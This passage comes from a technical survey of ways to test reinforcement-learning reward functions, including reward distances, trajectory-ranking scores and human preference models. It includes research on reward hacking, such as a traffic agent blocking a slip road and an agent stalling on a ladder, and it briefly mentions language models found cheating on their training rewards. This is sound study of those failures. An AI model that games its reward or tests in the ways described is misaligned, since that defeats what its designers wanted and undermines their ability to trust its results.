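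They illustrate the effect with eight states, a reward of 1 for every step, and random shaping. The canonical reward of every step should be 0. Over 1,000 simulations, it was exactly 0 when the data included every transition. The results had a standard deviation of 2.84 with about 33% of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing, so most of what EPIC would compare is leftover shaping. Their measure, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds more averages, chosen so that the potentials still cancel and most of the transitions it needs are ones that agents make.

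They also object that VAL requires an expected return for every state, which can take nearly as much computation as training an agent, the step these methods are supposed to avoid. Skalse and colleagues had already responded to this objection by arguing that the policy stays fixed, so the tester only has to evaluate it, not improve it. The problem of missing rewards hardly arises for hand-written reward functions, because the designer can calculate the reward for any transition.

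### Uses when the true reward is missing

The main objection to all these measures is that they require the true reward, which a designer lacks. Wang and colleagues make this objection to EPIC, DARD and STARC. A designer who could write the true reward would have little need to measure how far another one is from it.

Using a benchmark's own reward in place of the true reward can mislead. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines methods in which a language model writes a reward function and revises it based on how the trained agent behaves. On ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards from three methods had an EPIC distance of about 0.2 from the benchmark's reward, and those from a fourth about 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But the distances did not predict how well the agents scored on the benchmark (the rank correlation was −0.08), and they rose slightly over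 five rounds of revision. On four simulated walking and reaching tasks, the correlation was +0.08.

This may be partly because the distances covered only transitions made by competent agents, while an agent that is still learning sees many others. Another possible reason is that a reward function can be close to the right one and still be hard to learn from, as in the Hungry-Thirsty task. The benchmark rewards also have faults. In a set of tasks for humanoid robots, the same study found nine trained policies that earned at least 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped while facing backwards scored about as well. A small distance from such a reward is therefore weak evidence that a reward function captures what the designer wanted.

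Despite this objection, distances are still useful for benchmarking reward-learning methods. Researchers pick a task with a known reward, hide that reward from the method, and measure how closely the method recovers it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes distances as particularly suitable for this because they require no training. For example, *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, in every environment tested, its fine-tuning reduced the EPIC distance to the true reward for vision-language models that judge an agent's progress from images. A method that recovers known rewards may still fail on real human preferences, which are less consistent.

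If the true reward is hard to evaluate, a stand-in that is easier to evaluate can take its place. Gleave and colleagues note that EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true reward.

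A designer can also compare a simplified or shaped reward function with one they already trust. The trusted one may come from a careful comparison of trajectories, and it doesn't have to be easy to learn from. This fits Booth and colleagues' advice to write one reward function that states the problem and another that helps the algorithm learn.

Suppose the designer of the delivery reward forgets the discount factor in the shaping formula and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The resulting reward function gives 4 for returning to the depot and 0 for everything else. Its best policy is still to shuttle, so a fully trained robot would behave perfectly. But under this reward function, a robot that delivers once and stays at the shop scores no higher than one that never leaves the depot. The function's EPIC distance from the trusted reward is 0.45 instead of 0, which would alert the designer to the error.

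If nobody has a reward function they trust, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned ones by their distance from each other. They expect larger groups are more likely to be correct, because several methods arrived at a similar result. Agreement between methods is weak evidence if they share data or mistaken assumptions.

### Single steps and whole trajectories

Gleave and colleagues also tried measuring the Pearson distance between the returns that two reward functions give to the same set of trajectories. Like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), this distance ignores shaping only when the trajectories start in the same state (and, if they are cut off, end in the same state). In a task where an agent starts at random points on a line, the distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0.56, compared with less than 0.001 under EPIC. Testers who compare rewards on single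 transitions, as EPIC does, therefore have more freedom to mix data from different starting points.

Distances over transitions can also detect changes in the size of a reward that don't affect how single trajectories are ranked. In the driving example, changing the crash return from −50 to −5,000 leaves the TAC on the three single trajectories at 1. But the two reward functions are not equivalent, so a distance with good coverage would be above 0.

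However, a distance over transitions is computed without adding up the rewards of a run. On the board with the door, rewards of −1 and +1 per move rank the runs in opposite orders. EPIC turns any constant reward into 0 at every step, so if the data include only moves, the correlation is undefined and so is the distance. The tester would have to include transitions after the goal, where the reward stays at 0. Comparing the total rewards of a two-move run and a seven-move run is enough to reveal the fault.

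A discordant pair also helps more with repairs than a distance does. The designer can look at the two runs in the pair, but can't tell from a distance of 0.3 which behaviour the reward function gets wrong. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the TAC even though the true reward is known. It uses the TAC instead of judging trained agents because the TAC covers the whole ranking, not just the top. According to the paper, the list of trajectories has to be large and diverse. The same is true of the transitions used to compute a distance, as Mirage showed.

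In some tasks, such as the robot with its two corridors, no reward for single steps can match what the designer wants. There is then no true reward to measure a distance from, but a person can still rank the runs.

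## Choosing the trajectories and collecting the judgements

A Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) describes a reward function only on the trajectories that somebody chose to compare. For example, Participant 23's reward for Hungry-Thirsty gives commuting between food and water a higher return than drinking when food and water are close together, but a lower return when they are far apart. The TAC for one commuting run and one drinking run is therefore 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

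### Where the trajectories come from

Muslimani and colleagues advise testers to include runs that differ visibly in behaviour. They suggest training agents on several different reward functions and stopping early, so that the agents are bad in different ways. Human demonstrations, or runs from agents that imitate people, would also work. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* tested R4 with runs from the agents' own training, which took no extra work to collect but cover only what those agents tried.

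Muslimani and colleagues say in their main text that they followed their own advice in Hungry-Thirsty, but their appendix describes a narrower method. They trained Q-learning agents partway on the true reward alone, sorted the resulting runs into three groups by number of meals eaten (1 to 29, 30 to 59, and 60 or more), and drew four runs at random from each group. For comparison, an agent following the best policy eats about 96 meals per run.

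This method leaves some gaps. All the runs come from one layout with the food and water in adjacent corners, where most of the reward functions in the study by Booth and colleagues passed. The lowest group starts at one meal, so the list can't include a run in which the agent drinks from start to finish, although that is the best policy under participant 25's reward.

A tester can look for such behaviour by training an agent on the reward function under test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) pairs runs from such an agent with runs from a separate reference policy. In one task, an agent controls a group of self-driving cars joining a motorway, and its reward is the average speed of all vehicles. The trained agent blocks the slip road, which keeps the motorway traffic moving fast but stops anyone else from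 joining. An agent partly trained to shorten journeys would probably never do this. However, this method requires the training that the TAC is supposed to avoid.

### Twelve trajectories against 1,200

People can't rank thousands of runs, so Muslimani and colleagues tested how closely the results from a short list match those from a long one. They used 54 reward functions, 31 of them from the data that Booth and colleagues published and the rest mostly variants such as rescaled copies. They used the number of meals in place of an expert's ranking. They scored each reward function on a small sample of runs and again on 1,200 runs, then used Kendall's tau to compare the two orderings of the reward functions. They repeated this 50 times for each sample size.

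| Runs in sample | Pairs of runs | Average tau | Standard deviation | Reward functions in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.795 | 0.131 | 90% of pairs |
| 12 | 66 | 0.828 | 0.105 | 91% |
| 25 | 300 | 0.930 | 0.036 | 97% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.979 | 0.009 | 99% |
| 500 | 124,750 | 0.992 | 0.005 | over 99% |

The last column converts tau into the share of pairs of reward functions that are ordered wrongly, leaving out ties. With 12 runs, this share is about 9% at the average tau, and 14% for an unlucky draw with a tau one standard deviation below the average.

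Moving from 12 runs to 25 removes more than half of these errors for a moderate amount of extra work. A person can build a ranking by inserting one run at a time, comparing it first with the run in the middle of the list, then with the run in the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. This takes at most 33 comparisons for 12 runs and 94 for 25, if the person's preferences are not circular.

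The result concerns only the order of the reward functions, so a function that scores 0.8 on 12 runs could still score 0.6 on 1,200. It also measures the effect of sample size, not coverage. The 1,200 runs appear to come from the same kind of partly trained agent, and a behaviour missing from both sets of runs can't make their results differ, even if that behaviour is important.

### Larger tasks

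A task larger than Hungry-Thirsty allows more ways to behave, so a list of 12 is likely to miss more of them. Muslimani and colleagues used a longer list in their later work on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent has to land a craft between two flags. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from agents trained on different reward functions and chose the better clip in each pair. They did not repeat the comparison with a much larger sample.

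Random sampling is good at finding common faults and bad at finding rare ones, including crashes. If one in every 100 pairs the method could produce would reveal a certain fault, the probability that none of n independently drawn pairs reveals it is 0.99ⁿ, which is 86% for 15 pairs, 23% for 148 and 5% for 300.

The most direct evidence from a large task is discouraging. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. A language model writes candidate reward functions, the system trains agents on some of them, and a second model that can process video compares the agents. To save training time, the system discards the candidates with the lowest TAC on earlier comparisons.

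Ma and colleagues later tested whether this works. They took 400 preferences between trained agents, calculated the TAC of each agent's reward function on random samples of these preferences, and predicted that the agent with the higher-scoring reward function would be preferred. The predictions were clearly better than chance only when the samples contained about 100 preferences or more. In the main experiment they had collected ten per round for at most four rounds, so they concluded that the filter had probably helped little.

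Even 100 may be optimistic, because the preferences they predicted included the ones they used for scoring. An agent usually earns a high return under its own reward function, so when people prefer one agent to another, the preferred agent's reward function tends to match that preference and the other's tends not to. This makes the preference easier to predict from a sample that contains it. The result doesn't contradict the one from Hungry-Thirsty, though, because predicting which trained agent people will like is harder than reproducing the scores from a longer list.

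### Perfect scores for faulty rewards

Wang and colleagues make the more basic criticism that comparisons of pairs are too coarse to separate a good reward function from a mediocre one, however many pairs there are. They support this with two tasks. In DoorKey, an agent on a small grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Success earns between 0.1 and 1 point, depending on how long it takes, and failure earns nothing. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot has to run forwards without wasting effort.

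For each task, they scored the true reward, a shaped copy of it, two versions with a bonus for something irrelevant, and an uninformative reward function. The bonus was for reaching a distracting cell in DoorKey and for keeping the body at a certain height in HalfCheetah. The TAC was 1 for every reward function except the uninformative one, even when the bonus was large enough to divert an agent from its task.

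They propose a different score, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). It starts from pairs in which an expert's run beats a worse agent's run, and the calculation has five steps:

1. Estimate the expert's action values from the preferred runs. An action value is the return to expect from taking an action once and then doing what the expert would do. Wang and colleagues use an existing algorithm that looks for values which place the expert's actions as far as possible above those of a trial policy, moves the trial policy towards the highly valued actions, and repeats.
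2. Train a starting policy to imitate the rejected runs.
3. Improve this policy in small steps to form a chain that ends near the expert, and keep a few policies spaced evenly along it.
4. Run each of these policies from the starting state of each pair, and rank them by their average return under the reward function being tested.
5. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between this ranking and the order of the chain, then average it over the starting states.

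Each improvement in the third step multiplies the probability of each action by exp(A/α), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A is the expert's value for the action minus the average value of the actions the current policy would take, and α controls the size of the change. Suppose a policy is equally likely to choose either of two actions, worth 1 and 0, and α is 1. Over three improvements, the probability of the better action rises from 0.5 to 0.73, then to 0.88 and 0.95.

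Spearman's correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With five policies, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.9. Wang and colleagues kept five policies in DoorKey and 20 in HalfCheetah, with these results:

| Reward function | DoorKey, TAC | DoorKey, PPAC | HalfCheetah, TAC | HalfCheetah, PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shaped copy | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
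| Small irrelevant bonus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large irrelevant bonus | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

The PPAC falls as the bonus grows, as a designer would want. But these figures don't show that comparing pairs is too coarse, because the pairs were so easy. Each pair compared a fully trained agent with a half-trained one from the same training run. Both had trained on the true reward, so training didn't reward either for seeking the bonus. If neither trajectory visits the distracting cell, the bonus changes neither return, and a score of 1 on that pair is correct.

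One harder pair could expose the fault. Suppose the bonus is 2 points. A quick success earns about 0.9, while a run that collects the bonus but never reaches the goal earns 2, so the pair is discordant. The PPAC chain also contains harder pairs, because neighbouring policies have similar true returns and a bonus collected by accident can reverse their order.

The TAC also works on policies, so a tester could apply it to the same chain, where five policies give ten pairs and 20 give 190. Wang and colleagues don't include this comparison in their tables, but they did calculate the rank correlation with policies from two other sources, which were copies of the expert with added noise and snapshots of an agent learning to imitate the expert. For the large bonus in HalfCheetah, the correlation was 0.61 with the noisy copies, 0.95 with the snapshots and 0.52 with the chain. The choice of policies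 alone made a large difference, and it probably also explains most of the gap between the PPAC and the TAC.

### Two odd results

The published formula doesn't penalise a reward function for being uninformative, even though a constant reward got a TAC of −1. When all runs have equal length, a constant reward has no score. In DoorKey, runs end at the goal, so the sign of the constant decides the result, as on the board with the door. A positive constant favours the slower, half-trained agent and scores −1, while a negative one would score 1.

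The −1 for a random reward in HalfCheetah is also suspicious. If the reward were a new random number at every step, about half of the 50 pairs would be concordant and the score would be near 0. More likely, Wang and colleagues used one fixed random function of the state and action. Because the expert's runs all look alike, as do the half-trained agent's, such a function would tend to order every pair the same way. Another random function could just as easily have scored 1. If they did use a fixed function, the 50 pairs provide little more information than a single pair would.

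Wang and colleagues reported STARC distances for the shaped copy of 1.32 in DoorKey and 0.67 in HalfCheetah, but both should be 0. In HalfCheetah, the version with a small irrelevant bonus was closer to the true reward, at 0.25. The error must come from the estimates or the code, not from the definition of the distance.

### What the chain assumes

For the PPAC, Wang and colleagues assume that all the preferred runs come from one policy that is optimal under the true reward, and that all the rejected runs come from one other policy. Ordinary preference data rarely meet this assumption, because a run that wins one comparison may lose the next. The PPAC also requires the tester to be able to run new policies, while the TAC needs only the runs already on the list.

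An exact improvement in the chain may not raise the true expected return from some states, although Wang and colleagues state that each one raises it from every state. Suppose a driver can take the motorway, worth 9, or a mountain road with a difficult junction. The mountain road is worth 10 if the driver turns correctly at the junction and 8 if not, so an expert takes it and turns correctly.

Suppose the current policy chooses each road half the time and gets the junction wrong on 99% of its mountain trips. Its expected return is 8.51. With α = 1, one improvement raises the probability of the correct turn from 1% to only 7%, but it raises the probability of taking the mountain road from 50% to 73%, because the expert's value for that road assumes a correct turn. So the expected return falls to 8.37. The next improvement raises it to 8.75, but the chain has already placed a worse policy above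 a better one, and the true reward would lose points for ranking them correctly. Such reversals can't have been common in the two experiments, since the true reward scored 0.98 and 0.99.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge two limits. With few comparisons, the estimates of the expert's action values may be too poor to guarantee that the chain improves. A high PPAC also supports a reward function only within the range of behaviour that the supplied runs cover, and the same is true of the TAC.

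### What a preference expresses

The TAC assumes that a person who prefers one run to another would want the preferred run to have the higher return. This assumption may be wrong if the person sees only short clips, because people may also consider where a clip starts and where it leads.

On the board with the door, every move earns −1. Take two clips of two moves each, one going along the top row towards the goal and the other going back the same way. Both have a total reward of −2, yet almost anyone would prefer the clip that approaches the goal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar pair to introduce a different account of preferences, in which people judge a clip by its regret. The regret of a clip is the amount by which its actions reduce the best return the agent could have achieved. If chance plays no part and γ is 1,

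regret = V(start) − (total reward + V(end))

Here V is the best return that the agent can still expect from a state.

| Clip | Total reward | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the top row towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Back along the top row | −2 | −1 | −3 | 4 |

The two accounts can also favour opposite clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives an example in which one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other clip, a car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The scrape loses a little reward and the first clip loses none, so summed reward favours the car that is about to crash, while regret favours the car that escapes.

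Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and their co-authors tested both accounts in that study. They recruited people online to judge clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move usually cost 1 or 2. Participants first learned these amounts and drove the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. They could also answer "same" or "can't tell", but the analysis excluded "can't tell" answers. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

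They measured how well each account predicted answers it had not been fitted to. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for a person's actual answer. Regret was the better predictor, but it left much of what people chose unexplained. When the difference in summed reward was held at −1 or −2, preferences still depended on how much the van's prospects had changed during the clip, so people were responding to more than the sum.

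Comparing whole trajectories removes much of this problem. If two runs have the same start and the same end, V(start) and V(end) are the same for both and cancel out:

regret(B) − regret(A) = G(A) − G(B)

The run with the lower regret then has the higher return, so both accounts give the same preference. The runs can end in different states if both finish the task, because no further reward is possible and V(end) is 0 for both.

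This holds only when chance plays no part. On the board with the door, going round is the best policy. A person who judges decisions and ignores luck would rank going round above trying the door, even in a run where the door happens to be open, and would rank the lucky and unlucky attempts equally because the decision was the same. But the returns are −2 for the lucky run, −4 for going round and −7 for the unlucky run. One pair is concordant, one is discordant and one is tied only in the person's ranking, so the correct reward function gets a TAC of 0.

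A tester can avoid this by asking people to compare policies or gambles, or by telling them to judge only how a run turned out. Knox and his co-authors suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the design of the questions can influence which they choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes up steering people towards one way of judging.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose whole trajectories for the reasons above, but they note that a single preference between two long runs gives little information about which steps made the difference. One of their tasks, controlling a simulated patient's insulin, has 5,760 steps per run. The missing information matters most when a program learns a reward function from the answers. A tester who only wants a score can add up the rewards, but somebody still has to judge the whole run, and a person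 who watches only a few highlights is judging clips again.

### Mistakes and disagreements

People also make mistakes. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer on a share e of the pairs, regardless of what the reward function says about them. Without ties, the expected score is

observed TAC = (1 − 2e) × TAC without mistakes

If 10% of the judgements are mistaken, a perfect reward function scores about 0.8. Every other score shrinks towards zero by the same factor, so the ranking of the reward functions stays the same on average. A tester can estimate the mistake rate, e, by asking the same questions twice. If the mistakes are independent, the two sets of answers differ on 2e(1 − e) of the pairs, which is 18% when e is 10%.

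Mistakes are probably more common on close pairs. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for a version of the TAC without ties, such mistakes don't change which reward functions are best, as long as the person is right more often than wrong on every pair and some available reward function matches all the correct answers. The result assumes unlimited data and doesn't guarantee that imperfect reward functions are ranked correctly. Suppose one function is wrong on a single pair where people err 5% of the time, and another is wrong on two pairs where they err 40% of the time. On average, the second function will agree more with the noisy answers, although it makes more mistakes. This may be acceptable if people find those two pairs hard because little depends on them.

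Different people may also want different things. Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew Gran Turismo to compare agents by how well they won races while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship. Two people agreed on 78.5% of the pairs, a TAC of 0.57. If they wanted the same thing and disagreed only through independent mistakes, each was wrong about 12% of the time, and a reward function that captured their shared preference would have a TAC of about 0.76 with either of them. If they had different ideas of sportsmanship, no reward function could satisfy both. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish these cases, but asking each person the same questions again could.

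A majority vote doesn't always settle such differences. Suppose a passenger ranks three drives A, B, C, a resident ranks them B, C, A, and a regulator ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no reward function can match all three majority preferences. A reward function that ranks the drives as the passenger does scores 1 against the passenger and −0.33 against each of the others. Reporting a separate score for each person shows this conflict, whereas reporting only the average of 0.11 makes it look as if the reward function suits nobody.

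Muslimani and colleagues used ratings from six or seven people in two simulated robot tasks, Reacher and Hopper, and learned a separate reward function for each person. They turned the ratings into pairs, which saves work because 100 rated runs give up to 4,950 pairs. They leave reconciling several experts to future work.

Language models can supply judgements more cheaply than people. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4.1, which is now several generations old, compare the same Gran Turismo agents. The table shows how often its answers matched those of the ten people, and the TAC corresponding to each rate.

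| Source of preferences | Agreement with people | As a TAC |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% | 0.57 |
| Model with driving data and video | 74.1% | 0.48 |
| Model with driving data only | 71.5% | 0.43 |
| Model with video only | 63.0% | 0.26 |

With both kinds of input, the model agreed with people almost as often as they agreed with each other. It relied mainly on the recorded driving data, while the people judged from video alone, so the result may not carry over to tasks without such data. Average agreement also doesn't show which mistakes the model makes. If it consistently overlooks one kind of foul, collecting more of its judgements won't correct the score, and a reward function written by a similar model may omit that foul too. People can detect this by labelling a sample of the pairs, as Ma and colleagues did with 100, if the sample includes such fouls.

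## Whether agreement on trajectories means good behaviour after training

Suppose a designer has collected careful judgements of trajectories, and a reward function scores 0.96 against them. Concluding that an agent trained on this reward function will behave well takes three more assumptions: that the judged trajectories cover what the agent can do, that a reward function that ranks nearly every trajectory correctly is also right about the best ones, and that training leads the agent to the behaviour with the highest return.

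How well the listed trajectories cover the agent's behaviour depends on how the designer chose them, but an agent that keeps improving will eventually behave in ways that aren't on any such list. In Hungry-Thirsty, the best run that Muslimani and colleagues ranked had 90 meals, fewer than the best policy averages, so a fully trained agent would outperform every run on the list. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses 500 trajectories, but they all come from an agent being trained on the true reward, so they may miss the behaviour that a faulty reward function favours.

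### One trajectory in the wrong place

Take 100 trajectories without ties, which form 4,950 pairs. Reward function A ranks 99 of them correctly but puts the worst one at the top. The misplaced trajectory belongs to 99 pairs, all of them discordant, so the score is

TAC = (4,851 − 99) / 4,950 = 0.96

Under reward function A, an agent that always finds the highest return will pick the worst trajectory. Reward function B puts the best trajectory at the top and ranks the other 99 in reverse order. Only the 99 pairs that include the best trajectory are concordant, so B's score is −0.96, yet the same agent will pick the best trajectory under B.

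A longer list makes the mistake in A look smaller. With n trajectories, A scores 1 − 4/n, which is 0.67 for 12 trajectories and 0.996 for 1,000.

Few agents search so thoroughly. A simple model of a weaker agent tries some trajectories at random, then follows the one with the highest return. The table gives the average quality of the trajectory it chooses, from 1 (worst) to 100 (best).

| Trajectories tried | Chance of trying the top-ranked one | Quality under A (TAC 0.96) | Quality under B (TAC −0.96) |
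|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 83 | 18 |
| 30 | 26% | 72 | 29 |
| 100 | 63% | 37 | 64 |
| 300 | 95% | 6 | 95 |

Under A, the agent improves until it has tried about ten trajectories. It then does worse, because it becomes more likely to come across the misplaced one.

The model partly supports Muslimani and colleagues' view that the whole ranking matters for agents that learn while deployed. If the agent always follows the best trajectory it has found so far, its average quality over time is higher under A for roughly the first 145 tries and higher under B after that. The TAC is therefore better evidence about agents that try few trajectories than about agents that try many. If the designer deploys the agent only after training, mistakes at the top of the ranking matter far more than other mistakes, but the TAC gives them no extra weight.

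The model treats all trajectories as equally easy to find, which is rarely true. An agent can easily stumble on a lagoon full of targets, but it may never find a glitch that requires a precise series of moves.

### A small average error and a large loss

A reward function can also be almost right on average and still lead the agent to perform very badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation can concentrate on cases where a learned reward is much too high, so accuracy on the available comparisons doesn't guarantee good behaviour after training.

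Suppose the true returns of 100 trajectories are 1 to 100. A reward function gives the correct return to all of them except the worst, which gets 101 instead of 1. The average error is 1 point, about 1% of the range. But an agent that chooses the trajectory this reward function scores highest loses 99 points, the most it could lose. If the worst trajectory made up only one in 10,000 of the designer's data, the average error would be 0.01 points and the agent would still lose 99.

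A limit on the largest error in the returns would also limit the agent's loss. If no return is wrong by more than e, the agent loses at most 2e, because the reward function can overrate the chosen trajectory by at most e and underrate the best one by at most e. However, a designer can estimate the average error from a sample, but not the largest error. The regret bound for EPIC handles this with its coverage factor.

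### When one reward function can safely replace another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when an agent can safely optimise a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the true one. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under the two reward functions. The reward functions are unhackable if J₁ and J₂ never rank two policies in opposite orders, so raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. In terms of the TAC, no pair of policies is discordant, though some may be tied.

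In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which makes eight possible policies. Each reward function gives a fixed number of points per room. The last column below has been added to show the TAC between the two reward functions, computed over all eight policies.

| True points (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy points | Hackable? | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
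| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | 0.76 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | 0.53 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | 0.89 |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | 0.81 |

In the second row, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. In the fourth, it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth more.

The fourth proxy is hackable but has a higher TAC than the first, which is not hackable. It leads to better behaviour, since a robot that maximises it cleans all three rooms, while one that maximises the first proxy may leave the kitchen dirty. Hackability therefore shows whether increasing the proxy return could ever do harm, but not how well the agent will behave after training.

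The first proxy is safe only because the robot can't act at random. If it could, one robot might clean only the attic on six days in ten, while another cleaned only the kitchen every day. The first would have the higher proxy return (0.6 against 0) but the lower true return (0.6 against 1), so the reward functions would be hackable.

This is an instance of the main theorem, which holds in every environment with a finite number of states and actions. If the agent can follow any stochastic policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same expected return.

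The proof is simplest if policies may toss a weighted coin at the start of a run. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same return. Then some policy is best under both, and another is worst under both. An agent can achieve any expected return in between by tossing a weighted coin to choose between these two, so every other policy ties with some mixture of them.

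Suppose that under one reward function, a policy ties with a mixture that has a 60% chance of following the best policy, but under the other, it ties with a mixture that has a 40% chance. A mixture with a 50% chance then ranks below the policy under the first reward function and above it under the second, so the two reward functions are hackable. They are unhackable only if the two percentages are equal for every policy, which means both rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that depend only on the current state, for which this argument doesn't work.

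The theorem also applies to sets of nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, so considering only those policies doesn't help. But if the set of policies is finite and includes at least two that behave differently, every reward function has a useful proxy, one that is unhackable but neither equivalent to the original reward nor constant.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. It treats a tiny reversal in the ranking of two policies the same as a disastrous one, even if training would never reach those policies. They suggest a probabilistic version that counts misordered policies and considers how likely the agent is to encounter them. The TAC is a similar count, but without the probabilities.

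They conclude that designers have to prevent hacking by limiting either the available policies or the optimisation. One method they mention is quantilisation, which picks at random from the top few per cent of policies. In the example, the ten trajectories that A ranks highest are nine good ones and the worst one. An agent that picks at random from these ten gets an average quality of 86.5, compared with 95.5 for the true top ten, so it loses 9 points on average instead of 99.

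### Paying for a means as if it were the end

A designer who rewards progress towards a goal can produce reward function A by accident. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with three states: a common state, a stepping stone and a goal.

The agent receives no points in the common state, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability, ε. If an attempt succeeds, the agent reaches the stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per step. There it can stay or move on to the goal. At the goal, it receives M points and returns to the common state.

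With ε = 0.01 and M = 200, an agent that always tries to move on needs 102 steps per round trip on average and earns 199 points, or 1.95 per step. If the designer gives 10 points for each step on the stepping stone instead of −1, moving on earns 210 points per trip, or 2.06 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 10 per step. The best policy under this reward function is to stay there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible. Any reward for the stepping stone above 1.98, which is less than 1% of the reward for the goal, has the same effect.

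The theorem concerns proxies that mix the true reward with the value of each state, which is the future reward expected from it. The stepping stone is unpleasant but has a high value, because the goal comes next. If the common state counts as 0, the stepping stone has a value of about 195 and the goal 198. A proxy that is 98% true reward and 2% value therefore gives the stepping stone 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 195 = 2.9 points, enough to keep the agent there. Marklund and colleagues prove that any share of value, however small, leads to the worst possible result if M is large enough and ε small enough.

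A list of trajectories could easily fail to reveal this fault. If the agent in every listed run leaves the stepping stone immediately and finishes its last trip, each trip adds 199 points to the true return and 210 to the return under the other reward function. Both reward functions then rank the runs by the number of trips, and the TAC is 1. A single run in which the agent lingers on the stepping stone would reveal the fault.

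Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. If the values are used as the potential and rewards are not discounted, the agent gets a bonus when it reaches the stepping stone, but each further step it stays there earns only the true reward of −1.

Learned rewards can have the same fault. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by reward plus future value, a standard learning method that assumes they judge by reward alone will learn the value instead. In a practical example they describe, an agent trained with a learned reward on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge had to cross a ladder to fetch a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

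The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever an agent can rarely return to the goal but can easily remain at an unrewarding step on the way, though they have no general proof.

### More capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of how stronger agents behave under flawed rewards. They wrote nine such rewards for four simulations: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity over too small an area.

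They then made the agents' neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the simulation. In five of the nine cases, the larger networks earned more proxy reward but less true reward, and in four of these the change was sudden. In the motorway task, for example, smaller networks let the self-driving car join the traffic, while larger ones kept it on the slip road. A designer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would not have predicted this. In some cases, longer training, finer control or better sensor data also lowered the true reward.

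Pan and colleagues also calculated the correlation between proxy and true returns over 30 runs. It was positive in all but one case tested, yet hacking still occurred. The correlation was still informative, since the most closely correlated proxies caused no harm and the negatively correlated one caused the most. It was also higher for runs from barely trained agents than from fully trained ones, so a designer who scores a reward function on early runs may overestimate the agreement.

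Pan and colleagues constructed the flaws themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often hacking happens. One of the five cases is also debatable. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but this counted as a failure because the true reward was the cost of treatment.

Later evidence from language models is mixed. Gui found widespread cheating, while Anthropic measured a comparatively low rate. Stronger models can find more loopholes, but developers also repair rewards and change training methods, so these results don't isolate the effect of capability.

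### Correct rewards that are hard to learn from

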